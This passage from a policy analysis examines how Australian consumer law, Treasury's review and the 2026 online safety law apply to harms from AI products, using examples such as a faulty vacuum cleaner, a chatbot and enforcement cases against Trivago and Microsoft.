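Digital Rights Watch called the ACL robust, but doubted that consumers could use it against AI products. It argued that everyone can tell when a toaster doesn't toast, but ordinary people can hardly judge the quality of an AI system. Treasury accepted that early buyers often had no clear reference point, but thought this would pass. That may take longer than Treasury expected, because AI products change so quickly that expectations have little time to settle. Treasury also argued that case law would fill the gaps,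 but this requires people to bring cases, and Treasury conceded that there were still few on some parts of the ACL.

Suppose a subscriber asks a household-advice chatbot whether she can mix two cleaning products. It says she can, and the fumes put her in hospital. If the chatbot is a good, she can argue that it was unsafe and had a safety defect. If it is a service, she can argue that it was unfit for its purpose or that the company did not take due care. The company may also have misled her. She would have to argue about whether the chatbot is a good or a service, but the law's broad principles give her several possible claims, as Treasury would predict.

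Suppose a companion bot encourages a distressed man to harm himself. It may not have told him anything false, so the law on misleading conduct is less useful. If the bot is a service, the safety defect provisions do not apply and the minister cannot order a recall. His family might be able to claim that the company failed to take due care, but a regulator that learned of the danger beforehand would struggle to find a breach to base an injunction on.

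Treasury's preference for principles does not justify leaving this gap open. A general duty to supply safe products would be the kind of broad principle Treasury favours, while the detailed rules in this part of the ACL are the standards and bans for particular products.

### What had changed by December 2026

Treasury gave no timetable for its suggested amendments to "goods", "manufacturer" and the time-of-supply defence. It said federal, state and territory consumer ministers could consider them and their costs and benefits. In *Fitness for purpose in a different sense*, Atfield, Corsaro and Judge (2025) advised businesses to watch for targeted reforms. The 2026 Act changed the ACL's rules on unfair trading, not these definitions.

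The smart-device rules moved faster. The Cyber Security Act 2024 lets the responsible minister set security standards for connected devices, and the government made the first rules in March 2025, to apply from March 2026. A manufacturer must declare that its product complies and state how long it will provide security updates, so that buyers know this before choosing a television or home assistant. But the manufacturer decides the period, whereas Digital Rights Watch wanted a minimum of three years. The rules also cover only security, not whether the product keeps working well.

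The largest change came through online safety law. Treasury had cited the government's plan for a digital duty of care in its final report as a further protection against psychological harm. The government published a draft bill in September 2026, and Parliament passed it on 25 November. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), the law requires online services, including AI chatbots, to protect Australians from seriously harmful material and conduct. The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, had the maximum penalty raised from $109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue.

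Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that services must assess their risks in writing every year and strengthen protections for under-18s against material about suicide and eating disorders. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* describes an amendment aimed at chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them instead of human relationships. Children may still use chatbots. Legal academics quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) say the law also aims to let people sue platforms whose design or operation harms them.

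For the companion bot, the law is close to what the consumer groups asked for, which was a duty to prevent harm in advance, with large penalties, whether the bot is a good or a service. It is less certain to help the woman with the cleaning products, because a wrong answer about household chemicals may not count as seriously harmful material. The law also may not last, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

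The duty does not cover an appliance that injures its owner when no online service is involved. Sarah Hanson-Young, who negotiated the deal for the Greens, argued that technology companies should not get special treatment when "every product sold in Australia must meet basic safety standards". The ACL guarantees buyers that goods will be safe, but it still has no general offence of selling unsafe goods, so the company behind a chatbot now has a broader duty to prevent harm than the manufacturer of a robot lawnmower.

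## Enforcement, proof and access to a remedy

A right to a repair or refund is little use to a buyer who can't get the business to honour it. According to Treasury's final report, the 2023 Australian Consumer Survey found that 31% of people who had recently had a problem with a purchase and tried to fix it still had no resolution. A third of the rest were unhappy with the resolution they got, so about 46% had an outcome they could accept. Only 23% had settled the problem directly with the business. The survey covered purchases of every kind, so it reflects the system that buyers of AI products have to use but doesn't measure harm from AI itself.

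### What the owner of the vacuum cleaner must prove

In Treasury's example of a voice-controlled vacuum cleaner, the owner must show that it malfunctions in ordinary use to get a repair. If it runs into a display stand in front of the shop's staff, that is probably enough proof.

A customer will find it harder to prove a fault in a voice-controlled machine if the fault comes and goes. The shop may test the machine, find nothing wrong and suggest that she gave the command badly, so she may need a video of the fault. Treasury accepted that a customer's own input can affect how well a voice-controlled device performs, and that some products change their behaviour as they adapt to a user.

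Treasury thought she could claim compensation from the seller for the damaged furniture under the consumer guarantees if the damage was "reasonably attributable" to the vacuum cleaner. Treasury's discussion paper had noted that damages can depend on whether the loss was reasonably foreseeable and whether it occurred independently of human control. A scratched table is a foreseeable result of a vacuum cleaner that doesn't turn. Human control is harder to settle for a machine that learns, because a company could argue that the behaviour developed by itself after the sale, although having designed the machine to learn would weaken that argument.

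She could instead sue the manufacturer over a safety defect. Treasury's suggestion about the training data overstates the difficulty of this, because a court can decide whether a vacuum cleaner that hits tables has a safety defect without knowing how it was trained. The training data would matter more if the manufacturer blamed the collision on something unusual about her house.

Opacity is most harmful when nobody can see the malfunction. Treasury's example is an AI assistant on a shop's website that recommends an unsuitable product, which costs the buyer a lot of money. The cause might be a flawed model, an instruction to promote certain stock, or a vague question from the customer. The business holds the records needed to identify the cause, and may regard them as valuable secrets.

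Treasury acknowledged all this but replied that businesses outside AI also withhold information, and that a heavier burden of proof is appropriate in claims for damages because the parties have more at risk. But the amount at risk doesn't explain why the party without the evidence should bear the burden.

### A presumption of causation

CHOICE and its partners favoured an idea from the AI Liability Directive, a law the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system to someone with a plausible claim. Courts would also have presumed that the company's fault caused what its AI system did, unless the company rebutted this.

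The presumption was narrower than the groups' summary suggests. A claimant would first have had to show that the company had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, and that the output had caused the harm. The presumption would have been little help to the owner of the vacuum cleaner, because a manufacturer's liability for safety defects in Australia doesn't depend on fault. It might have helped the customer with the bad recommendation, if she argued that the shop had not taken due care.

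Respondents to the review were divided. Treasury rejected the presumption, saying that it would break significantly with legal convention and that there was not enough evidence Australia needed it. But Treasury had ruled out examining the burden of proof in detail, which makes its finding about the lack of evidence less persuasive. Shifting the burden would also not be entirely new. Under section 4 of the ACL, a business that makes a prediction must produce evidence that it had reasonable grounds, or the court will treat it as having had none.

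The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it did not expect agreement on it, and withdrew it later that year. Treasury's October 2025 report still described the proposal as under discussion.

A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, comes closer to what the consumer groups wanted. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, which fits the vacuum cleaner example. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer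 can rebut each presumption.

Treasury included this directive in its comparison of countries, but its discussion of the burden of proof considers only the proposal that failed.

### Does Australian protection match that of other countries?

Treasury's favourable view of Australian protections, its sixth finding, extends to Singapore as well as the EU and the UK. Treasury compared what the owner of the vacuum cleaner could get in each place. The table uses that comparison, with some additions from the foreign laws themselves:

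| Place | Remedy for the machine | How long the law presumes that a fault existed at the sale | Compensation for the furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | At least a repair | No presumption | Possible from the seller or manufacturer |
| EU | Repair or replacement, a lower price, or an end to the contract | One year | Possible from the manufacturer |
| UK | Refund within 30 days, then repair or replacement | Six months | Possible from the manufacturer, if the damage exceeds £275 |
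| Singapore | Repair, replacement or a lower price | Six months | Only through a claim such as negligence |

Treasury gave the EU period as six months, but a 2019 directive had extended it to a year for goods. It did not mention Singapore's presumption. In its hypothetical British example, Treasury said the owner could not recover the cost of the furniture under the Consumer Rights Act. It did not add there that she might recover it under the Consumer Protection Act, which appears in the report's appendix.

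Australian law has advantages over the law in the EU and Singapore. Its consumer guarantees last as long as is reasonable for the price and quality of the product, while EU law requires remedies only for faults that appear within two years. The guarantees also cover many purchases by businesses, as well as non-digital services, for which EU law has no equivalent. Singapore caps most claims under its main consumer statute at S$30,000.

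The finding is therefore fair about what consumers are entitled to, but not about what they must prove. Someone whose expensive robot mower dies in its fourth year may be better off in Australia. But if a vacuum cleaner fails in its third week and the retailer blames the buyer, the law in any of the other three places would help her more. The new EU directive will widen that difference within days.

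### Penalties for ignoring the guarantees

Making claims easier to prove would not help people who never bring one. In recommendation 8, the six groups asked the government to let the ACCC enforce the consumer guarantees with penalties. They argued that businesses had too little reason to take the guarantees seriously, partly because consumers found tribunals difficult.

The government's Office of Impact Analysis, which publishes assessments of new regulation, also describes consumers as often unable or unwilling to go to a court or tribunal. The Australian Treasury (2025) confirmed in December that regulators could not seek civil penalties or issue infringement notices for a breach of the guarantees. Regulators have had to approach such cases indirectly. In the *Valve* case, the ACCC sued the company for telling customers that they had no right to a refund, not for refusing to give one.

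AI strengthens the argument for penalties because the ACCC can compel a business to hand over information if it suspects a breach of the law it enforces. If refusing a remedy became such a breach, the ACCC could demand algorithm records that no customer would see. The groups expected it to do this in larger investigations, so a single broken vacuum cleaner would not lead to such a demand, but several hundred might.

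The review left this to a separate reform, which Treasury expected to produce more case law and encourage businesses to settle complaints. According to the Australian Treasury's *Decision Regulation Impact Statement*, consumer ministers agreed in November 2025 to introduce civil penalties and wider enforcement powers, and Treasury was to draft the law and consult again. The government dealt with unfair trading first, in a bill that Gadens' *New prohibitions on unfair trading practices on the horizon* calls the first tranche of the two reforms.

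The second had still not become law in early December 2026. In Autotalk Australia's *Auto industry backs penalties of up to $100m for manufacturer breaches* (2026), published on 3 December, a motor trade association welcomes "proposed" penalties for manufacturers that don't reimburse suppliers. A shop that provides a remedy can recover the cost from a manufacturer that was at fault, but if it expects the manufacturer not to pay, it has a reason to resist consumers' complaints. Treasury noted that most AI systems come from abroad. If the manufacturer has no place of business in Australia, the ACL treats the importer as the manufacturer, so the shop at least has someone local to pursue.

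### Powers, money and the cases so far

Some respondents wanted the ACCC to have new powers because AI can produce many breaches quickly. They suggested takedown notices like those in copyright and online safety law. In its fifth finding, Treasury concluded that AI required no change to the regulator's powers. The ACCC could already seek injunctions and issue public warnings, and changes in 2022 had made it easier to pursue companies overseas.

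This did not answer recommendation 3, which asked for resources to enforce the existing law. The ACCC has since received more money, but Leigh (2026), in *Know Your Consumer Rights This Black Friday and Cyber Monday*, lists it as funding to tackle misleading conduct in retail. Some of it could pay for a case against a shop that uses AI, though the minister did not mention AI.

The case against Trivago, a hotel comparison site, is the best Australian evidence that the existing law can deal with algorithms. Trivago advertised that it would help people find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid it per click. Trivago's own data showed that the top offer was not the cheapest in about two-thirds of listings. The Federal Court heard from computer science experts, found in 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and in 2022 ordered it to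 pay $44.7 million. A traveller who had overpaid for one room could hardly have gathered the company data and expert evidence used in the case.

The dispute over Microsoft's Copilot involves a newer kind of AI but needs less technical proof. When Microsoft added Copilot, it raised the annual price of its Personal plan from $109 to $159 and of its Family plan from $139 to $179. The ACCC bases its case on two emails and a blog post that didn't mention that subscribers could keep the old plan at the old price. Subscribers found that option only after starting to cancel. The ACCC learned of it largely from customers' reports.

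iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports that Microsoft apologised and offered refunds soon after the ACCC sued in October 2025. Microsoft is still contesting the case, and law firm Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (July 2026) sets out its defence. Microsoft admits that the emails and the blog post did not mention the cheaper plan. It argues that subscribers expect software to evolve, that the old plan was a temporary offer to keep customers who were leaving, and that its emails told people how to manage their subscriptions. It also points to a January 2025 post that did mention the plan.

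Maddocks doubts these arguments will succeed, because a court will look at the overall impression the emails gave an ordinary subscriber. That seems right, as a customer who wants to keep her software has no reason to press "cancel". The court had not ruled when Maddocks wrote. The UK's competition regulator has since opened its own investigation into the price rises, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

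The joint submission's examples came from the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply in September 2024. One was against DoNotPay, which had falsely claimed that its AI could replace a human lawyer and later paid $193,000. The ACL would cover a claim like that without amendment.

Another was against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed customer reviews with invented content. That case is a poorer model for Australia. The submission refers to penalties against Rytr, but the company paid nothing and only agreed to an order to stop offering the review tool. The commission cancelled the order in December 2025, after a change of administration. Under the ACL, a business that posts a fake review misleads its customers, but it would be harder to hold the maker of the writing tool responsible.

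All of these cases concern what a company told its customers or helped others tell them. They are good evidence that a regulator can enforce the rules on misleading conduct against companies that use AI, but they don't help someone whose AI product simply works badly.

### A digital ombuds scheme

Recommendation 9 would have helped the owner of the vacuum cleaner most directly. The six groups wanted an independent scheme with the power to require information from a business about an individual complaint, and then to decide on a remedy or compensation. The owner could have used it to get the machine's records without paying for a lawsuit. The scheme would also pass complaints to the right regulator, since a consumer may not know whether a problem with AI falls under financial services, health or online safety.

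The submission doesn't specify who would pay for the scheme or which businesses would have to join. In 2022, the ACCC proposed an ombuds scheme for complaints about digital platforms, such as app stores and social media. A company that makes vacuum cleaners may not count as a digital platform, but the submission describes a broader scheme for "all facets of a digital experience", which might include it.

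Treasury did not consider an ombuds scheme in its chapter on remedies. It referred elsewhere to ongoing work on the ACCC's recommendations about platforms. In 2023 the government had asked the platforms to develop voluntary standards for handling complaints themselves. Leigh's November 2026 list of consumer measures did not include an ombuds scheme.

### A market study and regular reviews

In recommendation 6, the groups asked the government to direct the ACCC to study how businesses use AI and how they control the risks. They modelled the request on a review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator. ASIC had examined 624 uses of AI at 23 financial firms and reported in October 2024 that some firms were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls. The groups thought the same was likely in other consumer markets.

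A market study would have helped both sides of the argument. Treasury rejected several changes because it lacked evidence of a problem, and the ACCC can compel businesses to answer questions in a formal inquiry, which a department reading submissions cannot do. In its conclusion, Treasury instead gave itself, the ACCC and the state regulators a general role in monitoring AI. Leigh's list doesn't include a market study either.

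Treasury also responded in general terms to Recommendation 7, which called for regular reviews of the ACL. It supported regular reviews of the ACCC's powers and noted that consumer ministers had made AI a priority for 2025, but it proposed no timetable for reviewing the ACL as a whole. The review that the 2026 Act requires will cover only unfair trading.

### Telling people that AI is involved

People can't complain about an AI system if they don't know a business used one. The submission cites a global study by the University of Queensland and KPMG in which 41% of respondents were unaware that common technologies used AI. Even so, the groups did not ask for a disclosure rule in the ACL, because they thought privacy law and the proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI might be better places for it.

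The guardrails were ten duties that the industry department proposed in September 2024 for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. They included testing, record-keeping and telling people when AI was involved. Treasury's discussion paper suggested that the guardrails might help prevent harm, and its final report advised regulators to wait for the outcome of the proposal before writing more guidance on AI. Two months after the final report, in its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of introducing the guardrails.

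Parliament passed the privacy reform on 29 November 2024, ten days after the date on the joint submission, and its rules on automated decisions are due to start on 10 December 2026. An organisation that uses a computer program to make decisions about people, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them, will then have to describe this in its privacy policy. The duty applies only if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

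That may help a customer when an automated system refuses her a service, if she reads the privacy policy. It does not entitle her to a notice at the time or an explanation of her own case. It does not help the owner of the vacuum cleaner, because a machine's failure to turn is not that kind of decision about her.
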